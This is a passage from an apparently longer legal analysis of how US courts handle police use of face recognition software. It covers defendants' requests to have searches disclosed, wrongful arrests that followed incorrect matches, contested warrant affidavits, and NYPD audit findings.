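Willie Lynch asked for the other faces that a face recognition program had returned in his case. In late 2015, undercover officers in Florida bought $50 worth of crack from a man who called himself Midnight, and one of them secretly photographed him with a phone. A crime analyst searched police records by address and then by nickname, but found no one who resembled him. She then ran the photograph through the program, limiting the search to black men in the county's booking photographs. She sent the officers Lynch's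 name, picture and full criminal record, and they concluded he was Midnight.

Rouse divides witness-washing into three steps, and the case shows each of them:

1. Police use a complex technology in a way that is critical to the case, as the analyst did when she ran the search.
2. A person acts on the output. The detectives looked at Lynch's picture and decided that he had sold them the drugs.
3. The prosecution presents only the human decision. The detective who credited "investigation" for Lynch's name added that he had then looked at pictures of him in a "known database". Both detectives identified Lynch in court, and the analyst did not testify.

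As Rouse points out, a detective could have given the same testimony a hundred years ago about a book of mug shots.

Pretrial questioning revealed the search months into the case, according to Police1. The arrest report had mentioned a mugshot system but not the face recognition software linked to it. The analyst said that the program had given Lynch one star, though she did not know how many stars were possible. Criminal Legal News reports that the other four candidates had none. *You Can See My Face, Why Can't I?* (Goldberg, 2021) quotes an American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) lawyer who compared the score to a one-star restaurant review. That comparison may be unfair, since one star could have been a good score on the program's scale.

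Shortly before trial, Lynch, who was representing himself, asked for the other candidates' photographs. The judge refused, ruling that they were irrelevant. The jury convicted him, and he received eight years in prison. On appeal he argued that withholding the photographs had breached the Brady duty.

The appeals court decided that Lynch had not shown a reasonable probability of a different result. He could not establish that the other men looked like him. His lawyer had chosen not to call the analyst, whose testimony would have supported the officers' identification. The jurors had also compared the officers' photograph with Lynch before convicting him.

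The point about the analyst is fair, because a defendant who tells the jury about a face search also tells them that a computer picked him out. The point about resemblance is circular. Lynch could not show what the other men looked like because the State had not let him see their photographs.

Vague testimony, which Rouse describes as a tactic, is not always the prosecutor's choice. In *Geiger*, Moylan approved of officers saying that they acted "upon information received", because a detective who repeats an absent analyst's conclusion may introduce hearsay that harms the defendant. In *State v. Branch* (2005), New Jersey's Supreme Court objected even to that phrase when an officer used it to explain why a photograph was in a lineup, since jurors might infer that police had secret proof of guilt. These rules protect defendants by limiting what a jury hears, but they do not justify withholding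 the search from the defence lawyer before trial.

### Arteaga and the thirteen items

In November 2019, a robber pistol-whipped an employee of a shop in West New York, New Jersey, and escaped with $8,950. Detectives sent a still from the security footage to a state intelligence centre, where an investigator found no match and offered to try again with a better image. The detectives instead sent all their footage to the New York Police Department (NYPD). A detective there took his own still from the footage, ran a search and named Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match". The employee and the store manager each picked Arteaga from a photo lineup.

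His lawyers asked for thirteen items about the search, from the name of the software to its source code. The State provided two, the matched photograph with its score and the top of the candidate list. The trial judge refused to order the other eleven. In her view, the NYPD was not part of the prosecution, and the search had produced only another photograph for the lineup. The witnesses' identifications had supplied probable cause.

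In *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023), the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, reversed that decision and ordered the State to produce all eleven. The prosecution had asked the NYPD for the search and had already obtained two items from it, so the judges saw no reason to treat the department as an outsider. They also rejected the State's argument that the material was only speculatively useful. Quoting an earlier decision, they said the defence has to speculate when it isn't allowed to see the document. Lynch had needed a court to accept this point, but he was appealing after a conviction. Arteaga appealed before trial, so the judges could ask whether the material would help him prepare a defence, without guessing its effect on a verdict.

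The court still let the prosecution use the lineup identifications. Under New Jersey law, the reason police suspect someone has no bearing on whether they ran the lineup fairly. The judges treated discovery as a separate question. If the program had picked the wrong man, the witnesses might have viewed a lineup that didn't include the robber. The reliability of the search was therefore relevant to how much a jury should trust the witnesses, how thorough the investigation had been, and whether someone else on the candidate list could have been the robber.

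The judges drew on *State v. Ghigliotty* (2020), which comes close to applying the admissibility rules to software that a party has not offered as evidence. A firearms expert had used new software to examine bullets, but the State said he based his final opinion only on work with an ordinary microscope. The court required a reliability hearing anyway, because the expert had been unable to reach a conclusion until he used the software. That reasoning would apply to many leads that software generates. However, the witness in *Ghigliotty* was an expert, so the rules on expert testimony already applied to him, whereas Arteaga's witnesses were a shop employee and her manager.

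The court treated source code separately because software companies regard it as a trade secret. It applied *State v. Pickett* (2021), in which a defendant had won access to the code of a DNA program that linked him to a murder. Under *Pickett*, whoever wants to withhold proprietary material must first show good cause. The defendant must then show a particularised need for it. The judge considers whether the request has a rational basis (including any expert support), how specific it is, whether a protective order could safeguard the company's intellectual property, and any other relevant facts.

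Arteaga met this test with a detailed declaration from a face recognition expert, who explained that nobody could judge the reliability of the result without understanding the model, its training data and its performance on images like the one in the case.

### The search in State v. Miles

The New Jersey Supreme Court took up the issue in a murder case where the defence had copied Arteaga's list word for word. On the night of June 5, 2021, someone shot Ahmad McPherson dead on a street in Jersey City. A bystander told police in a note that the killer had dreadlocks and that his last name was Collins. The next day, an officer showed a confidential informant footage of two men with dreadlocks, recorded about two blocks away a few minutes before the shooting. The informant had not seen the shooting but knew the men as "Fat Daddy" and "Parkz" and gave their Instagram usernames.

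According to *State v. Tybear Miles* (Fasciale, 2026), the officer saved Fat Daddy's profile photograph, submitted it to a regional face recognition system and recorded a "positive match" for Tybear Miles. The informant later looked at Miles's mug shot and confirmed that it showed Fat Daddy. Miles's sister and ex-girlfriend then recognised him in images from a grocery store's camera, taken about ninety minutes before the shooting, and a local man recognised "Fat Daddy" in the store's footage.

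None of them identified Miles as the killer. A doorbell camera recorded the sound of two gunshots but not the shooting. When the shots were fired, six men from the group that had been with McPherson were in view, but he and the man with dreadlocks were not.

The "positive match" looked weaker once the defence saw the results. Police appeared to have run two searches, each returning ten faces. One ranked Miles eighth, and the other ranked five different photographs of him first through fifth. The State Police had no record of a request in the case, and the public defender's office told the court it was unclear where the results came from.

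Prosecutors argued that face recognition was merely an "investigatory tool" that they would not use at trial, and that the informant's information alone would have led police to Miles. In a brief, the State of New Jersey (2026) added that it had already given the defence the police report, the Instagram photograph and the candidate list. NJSACOP (2025), the state's association of police chiefs, described the software's role as minimal.

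The facts give this argument some support. In Miles's case the program supplied the legal name of someone the informant already knew, whereas in Hale's it searched for people who looked like a robber on camera, and a stranger then chose among the faces. Miles's sister and ex-girlfriend were also much less likely than a shop clerk to confuse him with a lookalike. Police might have found him without the program by visiting the ex-girlfriend, whose name and address the informant had given them, though she later said she did not know whether Miles used the nickname.

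New Jersey's Attorney General conceded that when police use face recognition, it is prudent to disclose "basic information" about the image they submitted, the matches that came back and the general context. This information is more likely than technical material to help a defendant and is much less trouble to produce. The Attorney General wanted defendants to show a "strong need" before they could examine the software's inner workings.

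Other briefs explained why even basic information could matter. Michael King, a biometrics expert, told the court that police may set a low threshold for including faces so that a search always returns a full list. Unless the defence knows the threshold, it can learn little from the fact that a face is on the list. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitness identification, noted that the system could not have found Fat Daddy if his photograph was not in the database.

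### What the New Jersey Supreme Court decided

On June 24, 2026, the court ruled unanimously that the State must disclose which face recognition tools it used and how. Fasciale, who had also written *Pickett* while on the lower court, gave three reasons information about the search could be relevant.

It might help Miles impeach the identifications by giving jurors reasons to doubt them. Police had obtained a mug shot through face recognition for Miles, but not for Parkz or anyone else. Fasciale does not explain how a mistake by the software would lead a woman to misidentify her own brother. The reasoning fits the informant better, because the search produced the mug shot that the informant later confirmed.

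The information could also help Miles challenge the investigation, because his lawyer could question officers about how they had used the tool and what they knew about its reliability. The State said police would have interviewed the same people without the search, but Miles disputed this, and the court allowed him to test the claim.

Finally, the search results might point to someone else's guilt. One search ranked seven faces above Miles's. One of those men could have been Fat Daddy, although the defence would still have to connect him to the shooting.

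Fasciale wrote that Miles could not present a meaningful defence without both kinds of information, and that in most cases this information would be the minimum necessary for a fair trial. The court kept much of Arteaga's list but refused to turn it into a fixed checklist.

| Item on Arteaga's list | Position after *Miles* |
|---|---|
| 1. Software name, manufacturer, version and year | Disclose |
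| 2. Source code | Wait for a showing of particularised need |
| 3. Facial measurements used and their weights | Not addressed separately; wait if proprietary |
| 4. Error rates and how they were calculated | Disclose publicly available documentation |
| 5. Results in federal government tests | Disclose |
| 6. Original probe image | Disclose |
| 7. Edited versions of the probe image and a list of edits | Disclose |
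| 8. Matched database photograph and its score | Already partly disclosed |
| 9. Explanation of the ranks or scores | Disclose |
| 10. Candidate list | Already partly disclosed |
| 11. Size, sources and management of the database | Disclose information about the database; extent unspecified |
| 12. Analyst's report and notes | Disclose |
| 13. Analyst's name and training | Disclose |

The court reversed the order to produce source code and other proprietary material because the trial judge had skipped both stages of the *Pickett* test. He had not asked whether the State had good cause to withhold the material or whether Miles had a particularised need for it. Unlike Arteaga, Miles had no expert declaration in the record, and his lawyer told the Supreme Court that he did not know how helpful the code would be.

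The decision leaves Miles free to ask again. Leaving the code until later makes sense, because a lawyer who already knows the program, its version and its test results can better judge whether the code is worth pursuing. This sequence may also favour defendants who can afford an expert.

### How far Miles applies

*Miles* binds only New Jersey courts and rests on the state's unusually generous discovery rule, Rule 3:13-3(b), which gives defendants broad access to the prosecution's file without a special request. The main test is relevance, a much lower standard than materiality under *Brady*. Lynch's candidate list failed the constitutional test in Florida, but such a list could easily pass New Jersey's. A judge in a state with narrower discovery could therefore agree with *Miles* entirely and still refuse a similar request.

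Lawyers elsewhere can still cite the passages about a fair trial and a meaningful defence, which are not confined to New Jersey's rule. But the Supreme Court was reviewing a trial judge's use of discretion. It relied on the state rule, *Brady* and a judge's inherent powers together, and did not decide that *Brady* alone would have required disclosure.

*In New Jersey, Fair Trials Demand Facial Recognition Disclosure* (Lesley, 2026) interprets *Miles* as requiring the state to disclose any use of face recognition in an investigation. Lesley wrote it for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group that had filed a brief supporting disclosure. This interpretation goes a little further than the decision, because Miles already knew about the search and was asking for details. But discovery in New Jersey is automatic, so a prosecutor who knew of a search would now find it hard to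 justify not disclosing it.

The implications of *Miles* for other kinds of software are less clear. A gunshot alert gives a location, so it doesn't produce a list of alternative suspects or directly affect an eyewitness. The argument about challenging the investigation could still apply if officers stopped someone because of the alert. For a program that ranks messages, the defence could argue that its settings show what investigators overlooked. The court did not address either kind of tool, and its emphasis on the facts of each case leaves trial judges plenty of room to disagree.

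### Maryland after Geiger

A Maryland court had already reached a similar result under a different rule. In February 2023, a man robbed a phone shop in Rockville of about $200 and punched the sales representative. Police ran a still from the security footage through face recognition and arrested Craig Johnson three days after the robbery. They had found shoes at his home that they thought matched the robber's, but they had not found the robber's distinctive jacket.

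Prosecutors told the defence about the search only eight days before the trial, when Johnson had been in jail for almost a year. They then produced a three-page email, said that the search had returned only Johnson, and could not identify the program. The trial judge offered a postponement, but Johnson refused to spend more time in jail waiting. The jury convicted him after the saleswoman identified him in court.

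Nazarian (2025), in *Craig Donnell Johnson v. State of Maryland*, reversed the conviction. The State had admitted breaking the discovery rules but said the harm was limited because it had never planned to use the search at trial. Nazarian answered that this "doesn't matter", since everything else in the investigation followed from the search. The saleswoman had not identified Johnson before trial, and no physical evidence directly connected him to the robbery. A postponement would not have helped because the State had nothing more to give him.

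This ruling and *Geiger* answered different questions, although they seem to conflict. Moylan considered whether the trial court had admitted hearsay, while Nazarian considered whether prosecutors had given the defence what Maryland's discovery rule required. Nazarian did not decide the *Brady* claim because the State had disclosed too little to show whether the search results would have helped Johnson.

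The decision is also unreported, so lawyers may cite it only for its persuasive value, not as binding precedent. A Maryland statute, *Md. Code, Crim. Proc. § 2-504* (2024), now requires prosecutors to disclose face recognition searches, but it took effect after Johnson's trial.

*Johnson* addresses a problem that *Miles* left open. The New Jersey court told the trial judge to choose a suitable remedy if the State could not produce the required information, which could easily happen because the State Police had no record of the searches. In Maryland, the State lost its conviction because the records were missing. Nazarian warned that a weaker remedy would reward prosecutors for failing to keep them.

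### Trial court rulings in New York and Washington, D.C.

In March 2025, a New York City judge reached the opposite result from *Miles*, although New York's discovery statute seems broad enough to produce the same one. A sixteen-year-old girl said that a man had groped her on a bus. Police distributed a flyer made from the bus's security footage and ran the image through their own face recognition system without success. The Department of Homeland Security then told them that its system had matched the image to Muhammad Shah, and the girl picked him from a photo lineup.

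Shah's lawyer made a long request, much like Arteaga's, for material that included the source code and the scores for each result. Judge Jevet Johnson (2025), in *The People of the State of New York v. Muhammad Shah*, denied it. Homeland Security held the material and did not have to follow New York's discovery law. The judge also called the agency's software "merely an investigatory tool" and considered its reliability "immaterial" as long as police had conducted the lineup legally. She contrasted the software with a breath-testing machine, whose result helps to prove drunk driving.

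Custody is a real problem here because Homeland Security volunteered its result after seeing a flyer, whereas police in *Arteaga* had asked another agency for a search. The judge's reasoning about relevance is weaker. The judge relied on the lineup to show that the software did not matter, but a search that finds lookalikes can affect how much a lineup proves. The ruling also does not discuss the separate requirement in New York's statute to disclose information that tends to undermine an identification.

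Other New York judges have gone further than she did. Lesley reports that in *People v. Knight* (2020), a court allowed disclosure of only the matches. In June 2025, another city judge dismissed a harassment case, *People v. Zuhdi A.*, because prosecutors had not made enough effort to obtain and disclose records of a search. According to internetcases' *Facial recognition missteps lead to dismissal in New York criminal case*, the city's fire department had run the search with Clearview AI, a program that compares faces with photographs from the internet. Investigators had also unlawfully obtained a driver's licence photograph, and an altered version of it appeared in the lineup. The judge gave weight to that misconduct, so the case does not show that New York courts would require the same disclosure after an authorised search. None of these trial court rulings binds other judges.

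A week after *Miles*, Judge Neal Kravitz took a simpler approach in Washington, D.C. Police suspected Marquis Foster of shooting and wounding a man on June 8, 2026. They had submitted security footage to Clearview AI, then used the image it returned to find Foster in their own mugshot database. The victim picked him from a lineup of nine photographs. Two comparisons had taken place before the victim saw Foster's picture, and a mistake in the first could have carried over into the second.

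Foster's lawyer told the court she had never heard of the process. Kravitz said the defence was entitled to information about the program and that he expected prosecutors to provide it, according to DC Witness' *Judge Orders Information on New AI Facial Recognition*. Prosecutors said they were trying to get more information from the police, and the judge set another hearing for July 22. Biometric Update's *Judge orders disclosure of Clearview AI role in DC facial recognition arrest* discusses the order alongside *Miles*, but neither account reports that Kravitz relied on the New Jersey decision. His instruction does not specify how much detail prosecutors must provide.

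### How the defence learned of the search

In every case described here, the defence knew that police had used face recognition. Lynch's lawyers found out by questioning witnesses before trial. Miles learned from a police report, and Johnson from a late disclosure by prosecutors. If the officer in *Miles* had written only that an informant identified the suspect, the defence might never have filed the motion that led to the ruling.

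That makes these decisions a poor guide to how often police disclose searches. Rouse could find only three appellate decisions, while the NYPD alone has disclosed at least 22,000 searches between 2016 and 2019. Many of those searches probably led nowhere, and most criminal cases produce no appeal, so the comparison does not show how many searches police concealed. It does show that appeals courts have considered a tiny and unrepresentative share of them.

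A defendant who only suspects there was a search is in a much worse position than Miles. Lesley cites *People v. Clark*, a 2025 Michigan appeal, as an example of courts rejecting as "too speculative" requests to find out whether police used face recognition. Hale's lawyer would face the same objection.

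## Wrongful arrests and contested warrants

US police have made at least 14 wrongful arrests after relying on incorrect face recognition results, according to a count the ACLU published on April 14, 2026. The count includes only publicly known cases. *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) repeats the figure. In June, CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* put the number at "over a dozen".

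In several of the best-documented cases, officers had a policy or a printed warning that a search result was only a lead. Court records show how the lead still became grounds for an arrest or a search.

### Porcha Woodruff's arrest

On January 29, 2023, a man in Detroit reported that someone had taken his car at gunpoint. He had spent several hours that day with a woman he had just met, and he thought she might have drugged him. A woman later returned his phone to a gas station. Detective LaShauntia Oliver watched the gas station's footage, decided that she was the woman he had met, and sent stills for a face recognition search.

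The search returned 73 candidates, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). An investigator narrowed them to one lead, Porcha Woodruff. An analyst reviewed that choice and a manager confirmed it, but nothing in the court record explains how the investigator ruled out the other 72. The probe image was a low-definition still of a woman whose hat hid her forehead, eyebrows and hairline.

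Police soon arrested a man who was driving the stolen car, which gave them another way to look for the woman. When they showed him a picture of her, he called her Trinidad, the name the victim also gave, and said they were Facebook friends.

On February 3, a different detective put Woodruff's picture in a photo lineup, using a 2015 mug shot rather than the photograph that the software's search had returned. The victim picked Woodruff and said he had spent hours with the woman. That much contact would normally make a witness more reliable, but he had also told police that he passed out after drinking with her.

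Oliver wrote the warrant request the next day, and a police captain, a prosecutor and a magistrate approved it. Nine people, including Oliver and the victim, had by then played a part in turning the search result into a warrant. Officers arrested Woodruff on February 16, and as soon as Oliver saw Woodruff, she realised they had the wrong person. Woodruff, unlike the woman in the video, was eight months pregnant. She also had a large rose tattoo on her right arm.

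The case continued after the mistake was recognised. Oliver said she could not disregard a valid warrant, and a magistrate told her that a prosecutor or a judge would have to dismiss it. Woodruff had contractions in custody and went to hospital after her release that evening. Two days after the arrest, Oliver requested a warrant for Woodruff's phone records without mentioning the pregnancy or the tattoo. A judge signed it, though Oliver said police never carried out the search. The charges against Woodruff lasted until March 7.

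### Why Woodruff lost her lawsuit

Woodruff sued Oliver for false arrest and lost in August 2025. Judge Judith Levy found the arrest and detention "troubling for many reasons", but a magistrate's approval of a warrant normally defeats a false arrest claim. To overcome that approval, Woodruff had to show that the affidavit was plainly inadequate or meet what is essentially the *Franks* test for false statements and omissions.

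Woodruff argued that if Oliver had driven fifteen minutes to her house, she would have seen the pregnancy. Levy answered that a judge deciding whether a warrant is valid on its face looks only at the affidavit, and that Woodruff had cited no law requiring further investigation. Levy also rejected Woodruff's argument about alleged omissions from the affidavit. There was no sign that Oliver had known about the pregnancy or the age of the mug shot, which another detective had chosen. Oliver had reviewed a criminal record that listed a tattoo on the upper right arm, but the record did not describe its size, and Levy thought that leaving out the tattoo was at worst negligent.

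The way police divide this work makes such claims hard to win. One officer runs the search, another prepares the lineup and a third swears the affidavit, but the court mainly considers what the third officer knew. An affidavit can therefore mislead a magistrate even if every officer was honest.

In a friend-of-the-court brief, ACLU (2024) argued that an identification based solely on a search result is inherently suggestive. Woodruff's side told the court that it was not adopting that argument, so Levy did not decide whether the face search itself had undermined probable cause, although she found the brief's account of the technology's limits compelling. Her ruling is therefore weak authority for the view that a match followed by a lineup is enough for an arrest.

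In a footnote, Levy added that Oliver would probably have had qualified immunity in any event. This doctrine protects officials from damages unless they violated a right that earlier law had clearly established, and nobody had shown Levy a case that would have warned Oliver. Detroit police have since changed their policy and no longer allow officers to seek an arrest warrant based only on a face recognition lead and a lineup.

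### What the affidavit in Robert Dillon's case left out

Robert Dillon's lawsuit concerns facts that a police officer named O'Connell allegedly knew. Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, were looking for a man who had tried to lure a child at a McDonald's. A face recognition search led them to Dillon, who lived about 300 miles away in Fort Myers. O'Connell swore an affidavit, and police arrested Dillon at home in front of his wife.

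The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) lists what O'Connell allegedly left out, and ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) repeats the list:

- The probe image was of low quality.
- A licence plate database indicated that Dillon's vehicles had not been in the county in the days around the incident.
- The suspect was supposedly a "regular" at the restaurant, which someone living in Fort Myers could hardly be.
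- Dillon had vehemently denied the accusation.
- He had distinctive physical features that did not match the suspect's.

A judge could give Dillon's denial little weight, since guilty people also deny accusations. The plate search matters more, partly because it was also a software lead. If the complaint is right, police told the magistrate about the search that pointed to Dillon but not the one that pointed away from him. The plate result did not clear him by itself, since the cameras record only cars that pass them and he could have travelled in someone else's. But it fits with the distance and the physical differences, and the three together would have given a magistrate good reason to hesitate.

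The complaint alleges that O'Connell knew all this when he swore the affidavit. If Dillon can prove it, his case avoids the main weakness in Woodruff's, which was that the detective had not learned the most important facts. So far, these are only Dillon's allegations.

### Arrests based on a match alone

Woodruff's arrest at least followed an eyewitness identification. In Reno, Nevada, an officer arrested Jason Killinger in September 2023 after a casino's face recognition system flagged him as a man the casino had banned. Killinger had identification in his own name, according to his later lawsuit against the officer, and a fingerprint check eventually confirmed who he was. The officer made the arrest on the spot, so there was no affidavit for a judge to read or for a court to correct afterwards. Because the casino ran the search, a rule that covered only police searches would not have applied.

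The clearest ruling on whether a face recognition match can justify an arrest comes from Kentucky. *Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man* (Uniting Now, 2026) recounts the events as alleged in the lawsuit. On August 30, 2024, a man tried to cash a fake cheque at a bank in Florence, using what appeared to be a fake Texas driver's licence, and left when the teller refused. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a still from the bank's security footage through face recognition software, which returned an old booking photograph of Alain Vizcay Osorio, a Nebraska resident, and the Facebook profile of a different man.

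It is unclear why Kilmer chose Osorio over the other man. The lawsuit alleges that Osorio and the man at the bank had little in common beyond being Black and having facial hair, and that Kilmer did nothing more to check the match. Kilmer's department's policy treated face recognition results only as leads. Police arrested Osorio in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after he showed that he had not been at the bank. He sued Kilmer for false arrest and malicious prosecution.

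On November 6, 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss *Osorio v. Kilmer*. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report, quotes the central parts of the decision. On probable cause, Meredith wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone has committed a crime. He also saw "good reason" to believe that Kilmer would not have obtained a warrant if he had "painted a full picture" of how he settled on Osorio. Without this second point, the warrant would have been Kilmer's best defence, as it was Oliver's.

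Kilmer claimed qualified immunity, arguing that Osorio had not shown a violation of clearly established law. Meredith rejected this defence for now.

The decision was on a motion to dismiss, where a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would amount to a valid claim. Meredith therefore decided only that Kilmer lacked probable cause if the match was all he had. Kilmer denies wrongdoing and may still produce other evidence against Osorio. He can also raise immunity again after both sides exchange evidence.

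Meredith's view of immunity seems to conflict with Levy's footnote, though both judges sit in the same federal appeals circuit. They may differ because of how specifically each described the right at stake. Levy looked for an earlier case about relying on face recognition and found none. But the rule that police need probable cause is very old, and an officer hardly needs a precedent about software to know that an unchecked guess does not meet it. This reasoning is strongest when the match is the only evidence. It helps someone like Woodruff less, because a reasonable officer could think that a witness had confirmed the match.

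*Osorio* is only a trial court ruling, but it could make it harder for the next officer in the region to claim that no court had given any warning. Its larger limitation is the word "uncorroborated", because Hale's detective could say that the clerk corroborated the match by picking Hale from the lineup. Meredith's reported reasoning does not address whether a witness choosing the software's candidate counts as corroboration, and Levy also left that question undecided.

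### The search warrant in State v. Tolbert

An Ohio murder case concerns the same omission, but nobody has shown that the software picked the wrong man. According to *State v. Tolbert* (Calabrese, 2025), a street camera in Cleveland recorded a man shooting another man in the back on February 14, 2024. Paramedics found the victim dead at home the next day. Detectives used other footage to follow the gunman to the area around 403 East 152nd Street.

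Six days after the shooting, detectives watching a live camera saw a man go from that area to a shop. His build, hairstyle, clothes and walk were similar to the suspect's. They sent stills from the shop's footage to a fusion centre, an office through which police agencies share intelligence. The centre used Clearview AI and named Qeyeon Tolbert as a likely match. Police said they then learned that Tolbert was on parole at Apartment 1 of that address.

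The stills showed a man in a shop rather than the shooting, so even a perfect search could only have established who went to the shop on February 20. The belief that he was also the gunman depended on detectives comparing two videos.

Detective Michael Legg's affidavit stated that police, "utilizing the Fusion center", had "received an identification" of the suspect, but it did not mention face recognition. The ACLU's 2026 brief, citing the hearing transcript, adds that the search had returned "multiple photos of multiple people".

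The fusion centre's report carried a disclaimer telling investigators to treat results as leads and verify them independently. It also said the results were not "permitted to be used as admissible evidence" in court or in any court filing. The second instruction may have done more harm than good, because a detective who took it literally could use the name the search produced but might feel unable to tell a judge where it came from.

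A judge signed the warrant the same day. Officers found a 9 mm pistol and a black Adidas tracksuit in the apartment, and the gunman on the video had worn dark Adidas clothing. A grand jury indicted Tolbert on 13 counts.

Prosecutors told the defence about the search, and Tolbert asked the trial judge to suppress what police had found. He also requested a *Daubert* hearing on the software. The prosecution said it would not offer the match at trial, so the judge held only a *Franks* hearing on the affidavit. In January 2025, the judge suppressed the evidence. He compared the search to an anonymous informant and said a judge would have seen a red flag if the affidavit had disclosed that the source was "admittedly unreliable".

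On appeal, the prosecution argued that the affidavit established probable cause and contained no false statement, improper omission or hidden inference. It has a reasonable case, because even without the sentence about the fusion centre, the affidavit describes the gunman running towards 403 East 152nd Street and a man who resembled him going in and out of its front entrance six days later. Tolbert's lawyers responded that no footage showed the gunman entering that building on the night of the shooting, and that he had instead gone in and out of number 363. They also disputed whether police records listed the apartment as Tolbert's parole address.

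In September 2025, the appeals court reversed the suppression order because the trial judge had not found whether Legg had made a false statement deliberately or recklessly, or whether the rest of the affidavit was sufficient. It did not decide which side was right about probable cause. Law360's *Court Won’t Require Judge To Explain Ruling Excluding AI-Obtained Evidence* (2025) reports that an Ohio appeals court refused in February to order findings of fact in what appears to be the same case.

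The court also sent back a question under *State v. Castagnola* (2015) that could matter more than *Franks*. In *Castagnola*, a detective knew that a suspect had looked up someone's address in court records. He inferred that the suspect had used his computer to search the records online, but did not tell the judge that this was an inference. The Ohio Supreme Court ruled that the evidence found on the computer had to be suppressed. Under *Castagnola*, a court asks how relevant a hidden inference was to the judge's decision and how complex the reasoning behind it was. An officer's routine interpretation usually needs no explanation, but a judge should have the chance to examine a complicated inference.

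Tolbert argues that Legg turned a "likely match" into an "identification". This looks like the kind of inference the *Castagnola* test was meant to expose, because it relies on a program's comparison of faces and on someone's choice among the results. As Calabrese sets it out, the test depends on how significant the inference is, not on whether the officer meant to deceive, so it could apply to an honest detective who has come to think of a search result as an identification. Tolbert would still have to show that the inference had a substantial bearing on the decision to issue the warrant.

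The prosecution has appealed again. On April 27, 2026, the ACLU and three other groups filed a brief in that appeal defending the suppression of the evidence, so the trial judge evidently ruled for Tolbert a second time. The appeals court had not ruled by then.

### Why the count is not an error rate

The 14 known wrongful arrests are not enough to calculate how often face recognition leads police to the wrong person. That would require knowing how many arrests followed a search and how many of those were mistaken, and nobody has either figure for the whole country. The ACLU brief cites a Washington Post investigation that obtained records of more than 1,000 criminal investigations involving face recognition in 15 states. The 14 arrests do not all come from those investigations, so dividing 14 by 1,000 would not give an error rate.

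The known cases are also unusual because the suspects had clear evidence of their innocence. Woodruff's visible pregnancy ruled her out, Osorio could prove he was not at the bank, and Killinger's fingerprints did not match. Hale lives a mile from the shop. If he spent the evening of the robbery at home alone, he has no comparable way to prove his innocence. If he then pleads guilty, police will probably count the search as a success.

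An innocent person's arrest can be linked to face recognition only if that person learns about the search, and The Post found that authorities routinely failed to tell defendants. Journalists and campaigners, however, look for failures, and correct matches rarely make the news. The known cases therefore cannot show whether police who use face recognition arrest more innocent people than police who rely on tips and eyewitnesses alone.

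Documented wrongful arrests are good evidence of how safeguards fail. A single well-documented case is enough to show that a mistake can get past a second analyst, a lineup, a prosecutor and a magistrate. In Woodruff's case, correcting the mistake took weeks after the detective had recognised it. The harm can be much greater than a day in custody. The ACLU brief cites a March 2026 New York Times report about a woman who spent five months in jail after AI linked her to a bank fraud.

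A civil suit comes too late to prevent any of this. Woodruff's suit ended two and a half years after her arrest, and Osorio's had only got past a motion to dismiss more than two years after the incident at the bank. A suit may lead to compensation or push a department to change its policy, but it does not give a defendant the candidate list before a plea offer expires. A defendant may also be unable to sue afterwards. A federal malicious prosecution claim requires the criminal case to have ended in the plaintiff's favour, which would exclude Hale once he had pleaded guilty.

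## What records of deployed systems show

The lawsuits and appeals described so far involve a few dozen people at most. Audits, public-records requests and official counts cover tens of thousands of uses of software, though in far less detail. Most of these records show only that police used a tool, and a few also show whether officers followed their own rules. Reporters had to obtain case records and read the arrest reports to learn whether police told defendants about the tool.

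### The New York audit

On November 17, 2026, the inspector general for the NYPD, an office within New York City's Department of Investigation, published a report on the department's use of face recognition. According to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*, the inspectors found that police largely comply with the POST Act, a 2020 city law that requires them to publish a policy on each surveillance technology. They also found gaps in training, oversight and record-keeping. A department can largely comply with the law without following its own policies, because the law mainly governs what it publishes.

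News coverage centred on a figure of about 26,000 searches in 2025, but two articles from CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software, attribute the searches to different units. *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026) attributes all 26,000 to the Intelligence Division, while *Biometrics* (2026), published five days later, attributes them to the Facial Identification Section. Both articles state that about a third of the Intelligence Division's searches went ahead without a supervisor's review. *Biometrics* puts these unreviewed searches at about 8,700, which is a third of 26,000 and is therefore correct only if the Intelligence Division ran every search. Otherwise, the number would be about a third of the division's own total, which neither article gives.

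Department rules require a second team member to review a match and a supervisor to approve it before it goes to detectives. In these cases there was no signature, which a defence lawyer could normally use to identify who had judged the match good enough to pass on. A match can still be correct without approval.

The inspectors also reportedly found that staff had broken policy by searching with photographs of well-known people as stand-ins. Clare Garvie, then at Georgetown University's law school, described an example in 2019. NYPD detectives had a blurred image of a man stealing beer, thought he looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, and submitted a photograph of Harrelson instead. A search like this returns people who resemble the actor, whether or not they resemble the suspect. This can't be seen from the candidate list alone, which is a good reason to keep the probe image with it.

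The inspectors made 17 recommendations, and the NYPD said it was reviewing the report. The department had already revised its policy, but too late to affect the 2025 searches. The revised policy, *Facial Recognition* (2026), is dated February 4 and adds that staff lose access to the technology when their job no longer requires it.

Earlier inspectors could establish much less. The NYC Department of Investigation's *An Assessment of NYPD’s Response to the POST Act* (2022) examined the NYPD's published policies. Inspectors could not audit the face recognition searches because requests arrived in different ways and staff altered images before searching, according to Biometric Update's *NYPD uses obtuse language to avoid revealing what surveillance biometrics it deploys*. The NYPD then rejected 14 of the inspector general's 15 recommendations on the POST Act, including two about how it used and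 audited face recognition, the Daily Dot reported.

Neither audit seems to have produced an error rate, and the department may not have the data for one. Amnesty International and the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, which both want a ban on police face recognition, analysed more than 2,700 NYPD documents. They concluded that the department stopped tracking accuracy in 2015 after finding too many errors. More documents may become public. *The Fight to Release 125,000 NYPD Surveillance Records Might Land Commissioner Tisch* (Pinto, 2026) describes years of litigation over another large set. By October, that litigation had put the police commissioner at risk of being held in contempt.

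### Searches missing from the logs

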